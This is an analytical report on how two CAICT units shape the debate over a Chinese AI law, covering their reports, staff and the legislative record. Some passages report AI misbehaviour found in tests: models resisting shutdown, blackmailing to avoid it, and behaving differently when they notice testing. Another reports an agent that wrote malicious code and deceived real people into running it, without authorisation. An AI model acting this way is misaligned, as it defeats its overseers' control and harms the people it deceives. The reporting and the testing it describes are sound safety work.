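# CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute and Internet Law Research Center on AI law

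## The two units, their leaders and their route to the ministries

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a state research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is in charge of telecoms and industrial policy. Two of its units, the Policy and Economics Research Institute (政策与经济研究所, "the institute") and the Internet Law Research Center (互联网法律研究中心, "the center"), study and advise on the rules on artificial intelligence but have no power to issue them.

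China governs AI through a growing number of narrow rules. As of November 2026 it had no single national statute covering AI in general, and Chinese lawyers and officials have debated for several years what such a law should contain. People at the institute and the center take part in that debate. Their opinions may carry more weight than an ordinary academic's, since their employer belongs to one of the ministries that make the rules. It is hard to establish how much more, and the answer depends on the kind of rule and who drafts it.

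### CAICT and its ministry

A product manual from April 2020, 中国信通院's *新基建产品手册* (2020), describes CAICT as a "research public institution" (科研事业单位) directly under MIIT. Public institutions are a Chinese legal category that also includes state hospitals and universities. The state runs them, but they generally provide services rather than govern. The manual says CAICT gives "strong" support to national strategy in planning, policy, standards, and testing and certification. CAICT wrote the manual to sell research and services to local governments and industry, so the word "strong" calls for some caution, but the formal tie to the ministry can be taken at face value.

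That tie is visible in routine work. On 24 July 2026, MIIT hosted an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting on digital technology and AI in Chengdu. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), presented the collection of case studies there, according to the newspaper report *中国信通院院长余晓晖：从单点技术应用向全链条生态融合是亚太地区数智化发展的趋势* (刘 and 淡, 2026).

Less than two months later, Yu moved to the ministry. On 18 September Yu attended internal MIIT meetings as one of the ministry's leaders, according to the news site 新浪科技's *余晓晖出任工信部副部长* (2026). Yu's appointment as vice minister by the State Council, China's cabinet, was announced publicly on 20 September. *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026), the version of the announcement on the state broadcaster's website 央广网, does not mention a successor at CAICT.

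By 26 November Yu was also a member of the ministry's Party group, the committee of senior Party members that leads the ministry. On that day Yu addressed a national conference in Hefei on the supervision of the telecoms and internet industry. The ministry's account, 工业和信息化部's *全国信息通信监管工作座谈会在合肥召开* (2026), includes an instruction to the industry to get a full grasp of AI as a "key technical variable". CAICT's former president therefore helps run its parent ministry, with duties close to CAICT's own subjects, which gives CAICT good access. Yu's promotion does not show whether CAICT has influenced any particular AI rule.

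### Who works where

He Bo (何波) was director of the center in August 2026, according to *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发！专访中国信通院何波*, an interview by 袁 and 赵 (2026), two reporters at the newspaper *Time Weekly* (时代周报). They also introduce him as a scholar of the AI for Good Global Summit, organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. The interview gives a fair idea of the subjects the center covers, as he comments on copyright in AI output, on who pays when a self-driving car crashes, and on courts that reach different results in similar cases.

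Cheng Ying (程莹) was a senior engineer at the institute in May 2024, according to the byline of Cheng's essay in *人工智能法* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024). The title is a professional rank in China and does not necessarily mean technical work; Cheng writes about law. *人工智能法* is a symposium on a future AI law, published in a journal of Beihang University in Beijing. Of its eight contributors, only Cheng was from CAICT. The others worked at universities or at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

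The institute also works on subjects beyond AI law. In September 2026 it released a study of digital inclusion (who gains and who loses access as technology spreads), with AI as its main theme. The business outlet 第一财经 reported the release in *中国信通院政经所发布《数字包容发展研究报告（2026年）》* (2026).

Less information is available about the institute's leadership. ITU's short biography *Xin Yongfei* lists Xin Yongfei (辛勇飞) as a vice director of the "policy and economy research department", which is almost certainly another translation of the institute's name. The biography is undated, so it is a poor guide to who runs the institute today.

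It is unclear whether the center is part of the institute. He Bo's title lists the center directly after CAICT, without mentioning the institute, while Cheng's lists the institute directly after CAICT. The two units may be at the same level, or the center may be part of the institute and the newspaper may have left the institute out to shorten a long title. It is safer to treat them as two units working on related subjects, and not to credit one with the other's work.

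A third CAICT unit, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AI Institute), is easy to confuse with both. Hu Naying is a senior business executive in its department of safety and governance, according to *Naying Hu*, an undated profile by the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative on technical standards. Hu also heads the governance group of a safety committee in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, so the work involves industry self-organisation as well as research.

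CAICT also tests AI models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, list it among several Chinese bodies that have done substantial testing. The group's tests range from whether a model produces output that the government considers harmful to China's image to whether it could help a user make dangerous chemicals. The researchers say the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear, and they credit CAICT as a whole without naming a department. The AI Institute's safety department would be the obvious one to do this work. Nothing connects the tests with the two policy and law units, so the results don't show what He Bo or Cheng Ying thinks the law should be.

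### The ranks of Chinese rules

In the interview with 袁 and 赵, He Bo describes China's AI rules as a framework with several levels. The levels matter because a lower-level rule must not contradict a higher one, and because different bodies write the rules at each level.

| Rank | Who adopts it | Who usually drafts it | An example that touches AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Often a ministry working for the State Council; sometimes a committee of the Congress | Data Security Law |
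| State Council regulation (行政法规) | The State Council | A ministry or agency, with review by the Ministry of Justice | Regulations on Network Data Security Management |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | One ministry or agency, or several together | The lead ministry or agency | Interim measures on generative AI services |
| Local regulation (地方性法规) | The people's congress of a province or city | Local departments or committees of the local congress | Shenzhen's regulations to promote the AI industry |

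Most of the rules made specifically for AI sit on the third level. The best-known example is the interim measures on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The order that opens 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) shows how ministries make such a rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, passed the text at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023. Six other bodies, including MIIT, agreed to it, and the heads of all seven signed the order of 10 July. The measures took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there.

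The first article of the measures lists the laws they are based on, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A ministry can make a departmental rule quickly, but under China's Legislation Law the rule can add to the duties of citizens or companies, or reduce their rights, only if a law or an act of the State Council provides a basis. The list identifies that basis.

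In the symposium by 杨 and colleagues, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences points out that the existing AI rules have low legal rank, which limits what they can cover and the means they can use. Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law gives the example of the generative AI measures, which cover only AI services. Han attributes this to the limits of the CAC's remit. Products such as surgical robots and self-driving cars also need rules, and Han thinks a national law would have to cover them.

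A national law has to go through more steps. Zheng Zhifeng recalls in the same symposium that the State Council's yearly legislative plan, issued in June 2023, included preparations to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Such a draft needs the cabinet's approval before it goes to the legislators, and every ministry with a stake can object at the cabinet stage. An adviser to one ministry is therefore only one of many people with a say in the law.

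CAICT's influence on departmental rules depends largely on which agency leads the drafting. In April 2026 the CAC, MIIT and three other bodies jointly issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions or personalities, which took effect on 15 July. In the same week MIIT and nine other departments issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI. The weekly news digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026), from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reports both. By Chinese convention the body named first normally leads, so MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry, probably led the drafting of the ethics measures. MIIT was a co-signer of the rules on generative AI and human-like services, so advice that CAICT gave it on those rules would still have needed the CAC's agreement.

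### How advice travels

Xin Yongfei's career is the most fully documented example of a CAICT policy researcher working on government business. According to the ITU biography, Xin carried out many research projects commissioned by MIIT and by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Such projects let a ministry consult a researcher before it settles on a policy.

Xin also sat on expert bodies, including an advisory group on telecoms business and management, attached to a science and technology committee under MIIT. Another, on equipment manufacturing, was part of the China Institute of Communications, a learned society less closely tied to the ministry. Such seats give members regular contact with officials, but there is no public record of what they advised or whether anyone listened.

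According to the same biography, Xin participated in making policy on Made in China 2025, the state's plan for upgrading manufacturing, and on Internet Plus, its programme for bringing the internet into older industries. This is the clearest statement that someone from CAICT's policy side helped to shape a government text. But both policies were industrial programmes, which set targets and direct money, rather than legal rules on AI, and "participated" could mean anything from writing a chapter to attending a meeting. Xin's role makes it plausible that MIIT seeks help from the institute's staff when it drafts AI rules, but does not prove that it did so for any particular rule.

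CAICT has had another channel since February 2025, as a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer and colleagues find that the network mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. They write that its exact relationship to the government is unclear, although its leaders have credibly claimed official support. A second MIIT research body, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also belongs to the network. The membership is held by CAICT as a whole and does not show that the institute or the center takes part.

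Public commentary is weaker evidence. When a new rule comes out, Chinese regulators often publish signed "expert interpretations" (专家解读) on their websites, in which a specialist explains the rule and usually praises it. Regulators trust the specialists they pick. But the article appears after the rule is finished, so it cannot by itself show that its author helped draft the rule.

The same caution applies to what He Bo told 袁 and 赵 in August 2026. He Bo discussed the generative AI measures three years after they took effect, particularly how hard it is to turn their general duty to respect intellectual property into a test for infringement. He Bo knows the rules well and broadly approves of them, but does not claim in the interview to have helped write them or to speak for MIIT.

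Cheng Ying's essay of May 2024 concerns the planned AI law. The government had published no draft, so Cheng was writing for whoever would eventually write one. The essay also draws on inquiries among companies, which reported, for instance, that they could not tell where the official assessment of a large model ends and the ethics review begins, and that the two partly overlap. A ministry can use such information even if it disagrees with Cheng, and a research body that works with industry every day is well placed to collect it. Cheng does not say who commissioned the inquiries or which officials saw the results. The only funding that 杨 and colleagues acknowledge for the symposium is a grant from the National Social Science Fund, which supports academic research, and Cheng's proposals appear in the symposium under Cheng's own name.

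## What the AI governance and law reports say, and who wrote them

Cheng Ying signed the 2024 essay, but CAICT's long reports on AI governance name no individual authors, and most don't name a unit either. The four main reports appeared in November 2023, December 2024, January 2026 and October 2026. Only the first is clearly linked to the institute, and none is clearly linked to the center. The reports are institutional publications, so they don't represent a staff member's personal view or the ministry's official policy.

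### Who wrote them

The first, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*, covers large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Its cover names CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute and an algorithm security laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology. The Chinese original ends with the policy institute's address and telephone number, which suggests that the policy institute took the lead. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the ChinAI newsletter, translated the last two chapters into English. The policy institute's name also appears on CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), which lists more than 50 Chinese models that provincial and local governments had deployed.

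CAICT probably wrote the *Blue Book on Artificial Intelligence Governance (2024)*, published in December 2024, since it counts the book among its own earlier research in the January 2026 report. A bibliography in ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* lists MIIT as the author and CAICT as the publisher, but it probably confuses CAICT with its parent ministry. Neither source names a unit within CAICT. The term "blue book" does not indicate official status. CAICT adopted it in December 2024 for a series previously called white papers, according to a notice in its 2024 report on AI development, *人工智能发展报告*.

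In December 2024, the AI Institute published its own report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), which is easy to confuse with the Blue Book. The report offers companies a four-part scheme: systemic governance, then identifying, assessing and responding to risks. This scheme isn't evidence of what the Blue Book recommends.

CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), on AI safety governance, in January 2026, although the title is dated 2025. CAICT names no unit or author but thanks twelve organisations, including the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Tencent, Alibaba and China Mobile. Several of these companies also appear in the report as examples of good practice, which is a reason to read those examples with some caution.

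The subject is close to the AI Institute's usual work, and CAICT uses that institute's test results and builds on its December 2024 report, but this is not enough to attribute the text to the institute. Another CAICT unit, the Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute, wrote *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), on trustworthy large models, with the AI company SenseTime. At least three units have therefore published on the same questions, so a report's topic does not reliably show which unit wrote it.

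The latest report, *中国的人工智能行业治理* (2026), covers the governance of China's AI industry. CAICT wrote it with the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank. A listing on Sina Finance dates it 28 October 2026 and leaves the researcher's name blank. The two bodies say only that they "organised" dedicated staff for the work.

### The institute's programme of 2023

In the November 2023 report, the institute and the laboratory describe an approach they call agile governance (敏捷治理), a term they take from the World Economic Forum. They do not define AI governance in a single sentence. They argue that a regulator cannot just check a large model once before launch, because models change in ways that are hard to control, new versions come quickly, and nobody can see inside a model well enough to settle who is to blame when it fails.

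Under agile governance, a regulator starts from broad principles, stays in close contact with companies and adjusts its policy as problems appear. It steps in early because a company loses less if it learns early that a technology or business model is unacceptable. Companies may correct low-risk problems themselves. The institute finds elements of this approach in the EU's AI Act, Britain's guidance for existing regulators and China's measures on generative AI. Because these systems differ so much, the term gives little guidance on what a Chinese law should contain.

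The classification of risks is more concrete. It has four groups, with three risks in each:

| Where the risk arises | Risks in the 2023 report |
|---|---|
| In the model itself | Hallucination, meaning fluent but false output; unplanned "emergent" abilities; weakness against attack |
| For individuals | Narrower information and bias; attacks on personal dignity and over-reliance; emotional ties to AI companions |
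| For companies | Leaks of personal data and trade secrets; copyright infringement; unlawful or unsafe data transfers |
| For society | Job losses; a wider digital divide; deepfakes and attacks that endanger public safety |

The institute describes three tools for managing these risks, for use before, during and after a model's release. The first is filing, which requires a company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register its algorithm with the CAC and submit a safety self-assessment. By November 2023 the CAC had issued 151 filing numbers for algorithms that generate or alter content, 100 of them for generative AI. Companies in Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai held 87 of those 100.

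The second tool is assessment. Chinese rules already required companies to assess the safety of such services, mainly for unlawful or harmful content, but the institute found that testers had no common standard. One model came tenth in SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking, but near the top in one by the consultancy IDC. Developers also trained their models to score well on the tests.

Tracing, the third tool, means finding out whether a model produced a given text or image, and which model. A developer can hide a watermark in the output, or someone else can look for statistical signs of machine authorship. Both methods had serious limits in 2023. Watermarks worked better for images than for text, and OpenAI's detector recognised only 26% of the AI-written text in its tests.

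The recommendations combine law, standards, testing and incentives. The institute wanted China to press ahead with an AI law covering industrial development, ethics and "red lines". It also proposed an exception in the Copyright Law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works. Regulators would run trials in media, education and medicine, and use the results to draw up a list of models graded by risk. The state would build a national testing platform and official training datasets. Companies with a good compliance record would receive lighter penalties and an advantage in public procurement.

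This is good evidence that the institute favoured an AI law in late 2023, but it shows little about what kind of law the institute wanted. The proposal takes up one sentence in a report of almost 70 pages, with no mention of who would enforce the law.

The institute also recommended accrediting outside evaluators. CAICT has an interest in this, because more demand for outside testing would mean more work for it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, dates CAICT's third-party AI evaluations back to 2018. The advice still addressed a real problem, since the rankings contradicted each other.

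### From national rules to company practice

By January 2026 CAICT was writing mainly for companies. It said China already had a working chain of controls (algorithm filing, safety assessment and enforcement campaigns), and companies now needed to know how to turn general duties into daily practice. It held that governance should help realize the technology's value while preventing the risks that hold industry back.

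CAICT proposes a framework of "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and use of a model. A developer, for example, would set limits on acceptable risk, filter the training data and have a "red team" attack the model before release. A bank that deploys the model would check its servers and software for weaknesses, then monitor the answers that customers receive.

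The new report also groups risks differently. It separates "endogenous" risks, which come from the technology, from "derivative" risks, which come from its use and can spread from individuals to groups and then to society. Many of the examples are the same as in 2023, including bias, false information, job losses and emotional dependence, but some now have figures. Tests by the AI Institute found hallucinations in more than 10% of the output of language models and more than 30% for models that also handle images or sound. CAICT does not describe the test questions, so these rates are hard to compare with other results.

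The clearest addition is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The 2023 report mentions them once, in a list of uses for an older type of AI. In 2026 CAICT describes a shift from "language generator" to "task executor" and treats agents as a separate security problem. Some software for building agents accepts any request that seems to come from the same computer, without checking the sender. An attacker can exploit this to make an agent use its tools without permission. CAICT recommends verifying agents' identities, limiting their permissions, and assessing their effects on users and on the owners of the apps they operate. One of its examples is an OpenAI agent that pauses if the user leaves while it is working in an email or bank account.

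The institute and the laboratory were concerned about loss of control from the start. In 2023 they called it a typical ethical risk of large models and warned that a model might develop abilities nobody had predicted. Their evidence was weak. They cited unnamed researchers who feared that AI could become the dominant force on Earth, and a story that ChatGPT, provoked by a user, had threatened to reveal the user's address. Their main remedy was "value alignment", or making a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions. They discussed training on human feedback in some detail, and conceded that it is costly to scale up and depends on the values of the people who give the feedback.

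*Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that a CAICT benchmark the following year included tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's output, and suggests this may be a sign of concern about control. Such tests measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do as an agent.

The 2026 report has much better evidence. CAICT cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when faced with shutdown. A third study found that some models behave more safely when they notice they are being tested. The testers designed these situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates do not indicate how often it happens in normal use. CAICT reports no shutdown experiments of its own.

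It does propose specific checks. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, hide a test inside a routine task, or read the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. CAICT's safety benchmark now also has a "frontier" section. But most of the report covers ordinary problems such as false answers, insecure software and poor data. The possibility that AI will surpass human intelligence and act against human interests comes up mainly in the closing outlook, as a matter for the distant future.

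Testing and self-regulation have grown since 2023. More than 30 organisations joined CAICT in the benchmark, which has over a million test items. CAICT still complains that the industry lacks an agreed test, much as the institute did in 2023. CAICT also drafted voluntary safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in December 2024. Twenty-two companies had signed by the time of the report, and 18 had published accounts of what they were doing. CAICT suggests outside tests to check these accounts.

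The 2026 report does not call for an AI law, but it advises companies rather than legislators and may come from a different unit, so this does not show that the institute had changed its mind. The legal background had also changed since 2023, when the institute expected the EU's AI Act to shape rules around the world. By 2026, CAICT was describing European plans to simplify the Act and delay parts of it until as late as 2028.

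The basic attitude has hardly changed. The institute wrote in 2023 that governance should not focus only on risk control or only on efficiency. In the abstract of the October 2026 report, CAICT and its partner write of a "dynamic balance" between encouraging innovation and preventing risk, and give development and security equal weight. They aim to promote international exchange on the rules by explaining China's values, institutions, priorities and experience, and their significance for the world. The abstract presents China's governance as a success and proposes no new statute. The report is a weak source for disagreements inside China because it was co-written by a foreign-policy think tank and is meant for an international audience.

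### One recommendation and the rules that followed

In November 2023 the institute recommended that platforms get better at adding and recognising labels on AI-generated content, that China adopt one standard for recognising them, and that the government encourage third parties to develop free labelling tools. This advice can be compared fairly directly with later rules on labelling.

In March 2025 the CAC, MIIT and two other bodies issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, the technical information stored with it. Platforms must check the metadata of files that users upload. A mandatory national standard sets the format. These rules closely match the first two parts of the recommendation.

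The match is still poor evidence of influence, because China had labelling rules before the institute made its proposal. The 2023 report lists them, including the generative AI measures and a technical guide to labels for text, images, audio and video. It also mentions a Chinese standard that already called for hidden marks in metadata. The institute was asking regulators to extend a policy they had already adopted. The match shows agreement at most, though CAICT staff may have given advice in private.

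In January 2026 CAICT reported that, despite the labelling rules, a large amount of AI content on short-video platforms still had no label. Hidden labels were expensive to detect, platforms did not reliably recognise one another's labels, and compressing or editing a file often removed its metadata.

Shared instructions from above are the most likely explanation for some other recommendations. In October 2023, a month before the institute's report, Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for agile governance, a system for testing AI by level of risk, and management by category and grade. All three are central to the institute's advice, and its report cites the Initiative.

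Official bodies also drew on the Initiative. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement it. MIIT and other bodies jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a plan for AI standards whose Chinese text opens by referring to the Initiative and to instructions from the Party leadership and the State Council. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) finds that the most notable changes in China's domestic AI governance in 2024 came in national guidance and voluntary standards. When CAICT and a ministry both recommend grading risks and testing more, they may just be following the same instructions.

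The institute warned in 2023 that AI companions could weaken human relationships and steer users' emotions. In January 2026 CAICT gave more detailed advice, recommending that companies monitor how long people use such services and how attached they become, and intervene if necessary. That report cites draft rules on human-like services that the regulator, the CAC, had already issued, so its advice cannot have prompted them.

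Even the call for an AI law followed the government's lead, since the State Council's plan to prepare a draft came five months earlier.

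## Whether China needs one AI law, and of what kind

### The legislative record

The State Council's plan of June 2023 to prepare a draft AI law did not produce a statute. In March 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress was still promising only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, according to the newspaper 环球时报 (2026).

On 11 May 2026 both bodies published their plans for the year. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. The State Council also promised to improve the rules on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI.

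The Standing Committee was less committed. Its plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills already under review and 19 for a first review. AI is in a third group, for which the responsible bodies are to do research and drafting and the Standing Committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). The plan names a telecommunications law and several other statutes in that group, but lists AI only as a subject for legislation. It sets no deadline for an AI bill.

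On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the state planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, described two lines of work on AI legislation, according to 覃 (2026) in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, a Caixin report. One is a "basic, comprehensive" law as the main structure of China's AI rules. The other is separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The government therefore wants both a general law and narrow rules, and it is working on the narrow rules without waiting for the general law. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions with twelve measures on data for AI, as 高 (2026) reports in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*.

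### Cheng Ying's four relations

In the May 2024 essay in the symposium by 杨 and colleagues, Cheng Ying takes the need for an AI law as settled, calling it a major decision of the Party leadership. Cheng discusses the law's place among China's other rules, which depends on four relations.

The first choice is between a promotion law (促进法), which offers support, and a management law (管理法), which imposes duties. Cheng wants one statute to do both. It would support research, training, data and computing power, and set out companies' duties and regulators' responsibilities. Cheng would apply the duties through agile governance, the approach in the institute's 2023 report, with lenient treatment for companies that correct problems afterwards.

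People who agree on combining the two can still disagree about the balance. Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law wrote in the same symposium that safety should be a basic purpose of the law and run through all of it. By August 2026, Yang was arguing for "weak regulation, strong promotion". Yang's *立法如何促进人工智能创新发展* (2026) treats regulation as a necessary means and a minimum standard, and development as the final goal.

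The second relation Cheng discusses is between the general law and laws for particular sectors. Cheng thinks the general law is "better coarse than fine" (宜粗不宜细). It would state principles to guide sector legislation, or provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Sector statutes would settle practical matters such as which self-driving cars may enter road tests and who is liable when medical AI causes harm.

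Cheng gives little reason for this division, but Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law gives one in the symposium. Self-driving cars mainly raise questions about accidents, face recognition about personal data, and generative AI about copyright, so a clause broad enough to cover all three may resolve few of the questions in any of them.

Self-driving cars are another example of how detailed rules can develop from trials. Shenzhen adopted China's first local regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, and national bodies have issued notices on road pilots. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds that rules on self-driving and financial AI both moved from local experiments towards national standards. A detailed national AI law would risk setting rules before the trials had produced results.

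The third relation is between new law and existing law. Cheng notes that the Civil Code, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law already partly cover deepfakes and face recognition. The new law should fit with them. It should set up one system of assessment and review and make clear which bodies supervise it, because companies had complained that model assessments and ethics reviews overlap.

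There is a good legal reason to do this in a statute, because a national law could replace both procedures. The CAC leads on one and MIIT probably on the other, and neither can abolish the other's procedure through its own departmental rule. The complaint was still current in October 2026, when Zhejiang University published another expert draft of an AI law. *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (易 and 单, 2026) reports scholars as saying that the draft responds to companies' objections to duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

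The last relation is between domestic law and international governance. Cheng wants a flexible law that keeps in step with international rules and gives China a legal basis to help shape them. This fits the preference for broad principles, since a detailed statute would be harder to adjust, but Cheng derives no specific provision from this aim.

### He Bo on enforcement and timing

He Bo's emphasis was different in August 2026, when he told 袁 and 赵 that the basic legal framework for AI had taken shape and that the main difficulty was putting it into practice. He said many problems would not arise if everyone followed the existing rules. Companies may do whatever the law does not forbid.

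Some evidence supports this view. The prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报 reports in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that in September 2025 police found that a company selling training data had processed face data without the required privacy assessment, and punished it. The rule already existed, but the company had ignored it. The short videos that still lack the compulsory AI label are a similar case.

But enforcement is limited by the quality of the rules. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's recent AI measures gave the public little protection and served largely to signal support for the industry. Zhang wrote before the rules on labelling and AI companions, so this judgment may now be too harsh. Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences makes a more lasting objection in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), arguing that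 scattered rules leave gaps and cause duplicate supervision. Stricter enforcement would not fill the gaps, and it could make the duplication more burdensome.

He Bo does not oppose a comprehensive law. He Bo says specialists have stopped debating whether to legislate and now discuss when to do it and what kind of law to write.

He Bo uses the Collingridge dilemma to discuss when to regulate AI. While a technology is new, regulators can change its course fairly easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once they can see the effects, the technology is widely used and hard to control. He Bo thinks AI is at the critical point between these stages, and cites American export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models as a sign that governments are intervening earlier.

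The dilemma explains why the choice is hard, but it does not settle when to legislate, because both sides can use it. Supporters of an early law can stress the risk of losing control, and opponents how little anyone knows about next year's products.

China's practice of small, fast and flexible legislation (小快灵) is a way to reduce the harm a mistake can do. He Bo says that in AI this means departmental rules on narrow problems, which a ministry can revise without going back to the legislature. The measures on generative AI took effect less than three months after the CAC passed them, while the AI law was still at the preparatory stage almost three years after the State Council's first plan.

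The method has official backing well beyond AI. *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (冀, 2026) reports that Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, praised the method at a press conference on 27 May 2026 and promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. The recent work Wu described included State Council regulations on supplies for cruise ships and on intellectual property disputes with foreign parties, so small rules do not have to be low-ranking, although most of those on AI are.

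The main weakness of China's existing AI rules is that each ministry regulates its own field. Liu Yanhong of China University of Political Science and Law told 检察日报 that scattered legislation does not allow systematic supervision of AI's risks. Liu also rejects a unified law, as unsuited to the speed of AI development in China, and prefers a "coordinated" model between the two. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University would rely mostly on existing laws, amending them repeatedly as problems appear.

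He Bo takes no side on whether a high-ranking statute should be simple and leave room for later adjustment or try to answer every question, saying the issue needs more discussion. Cheng's preference for a short law of principles therefore cannot be taken as the view of the center or of CAICT.

### Agents that act without permission

The incident that prompted the interview is a hard test of the claim that the basic framework exists. On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, as 袁 and 赵 report, an agent wrote malicious code and created false online identities. It then contacted real people through a file-transfer service and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. The testers had not previously seen an agent deceive real people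 this seriously without being prompted to.

Chinese law would cover part of such a case. It already forbids people to spread malicious programs, so a company that ordered an agent to do so would be breaking the law, but here nobody gave the order. The measures on generative AI apply only to public services, so they would not cover an agent that misbehaves in a test before release. He Bo mentions national guidance on agents from 2026, but such guidance normally sets policy and does not create enforceable duties. Better enforcement alone would probably not be enough here.

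A comprehensive law could cover more. The law schools' draft of March 2024, available in English as Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), applies to developing AI as well as providing and using it. It would require developers and providers to assess safety risks and set up human supervision. It would also cover activities abroad that may affect China's security or the rights of people and organisations in China.

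It would still leave some cases out. In the symposium by 杨 and colleagues, Han Xuzhi, one of its drafters, argues for exempting pure scientific research and regulating development only when it is meant to lead to a product or service. Under that approach, the law would apply to a company testing its next agent, but perhaps not to a university lab running the same experiment.

### Whether broad principles give companies certainty

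The duty of human supervision in the law schools' draft also shows the problem with broad principles, because it does not specify how closely someone must watch a company's agent or which actions need a person's approval. The duty to respect intellectual property in the generative AI measures is similarly vague, and He Bo finds it hard to turn into a test for infringement. Moving a vague duty from a departmental rule into a law would not make it clearer.

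The two main drafts by scholars try to make the duties more predictable. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the first, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhou Hui explains its second version in the symposium. Companies would need a licence for any development or service on a "negative list". Providers of services outside the list would have to file with the regulator only once those services reach a certain number of users, and development outside it would need no filing. The drafters avoided risk grades because unclear criteria could disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs.

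The law schools would instead impose extra duties on "critical AI", which includes systems used in critical infrastructure, systems with a major effect on people's personal rights, and foundation models above a certain level of ability. The regulator would adjust the categories as the technology changes. This makes the law easier to keep up to date, but companies could be less sure that a product outside the critical category this year will stay outside it next year. Zhou's draft is more predictable, provided the regulator does not keep changing the list.

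Cheng was one of the seven drafters of the law schools' text, which is the most direct evidence that someone from the institute has helped to write an AI law, though an unofficial one. The draft is more detailed than Cheng's advice to be "better coarse than fine" would suggest. It has at least 94 articles and covers nine special uses of AI, including self-driving cars and medicine, the two fields that Cheng's essay would leave to sector statutes. Zheng, another drafter, describes such provisions as guidance for later sector laws, so the draft and the essay are compatible. The essay is the better guide to Cheng's own views, because the draft is a group's work.

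Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubts that a general law should come first. In a July 2026 interview with *Legal Daily* (法治日报), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (陈 2026), Zhi said that AI's uses vary too much for one law to fit them closely, and that a statute that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. Zhi would continue with sector rules, learn from court cases and local experiments, and pass a unified law once legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi gives no way to tell when China has met them, so they could justify waiting almost indefinitely.

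The local experiments are well under way. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an October report in a state news magazine, describes draft regulations in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou and several other places. Its main interviewees are academics and local officials, not CAICT staff, so it adds nothing on what the institute or the center thinks. The drafts have much in common, including safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labels, which national legislators could copy, as Zhi hopes. But the interviewees also say that local rules cannot settle who is responsible for AI, what rights citizens have, or how regions should work together. Those points will still need national law, even after more local experience.

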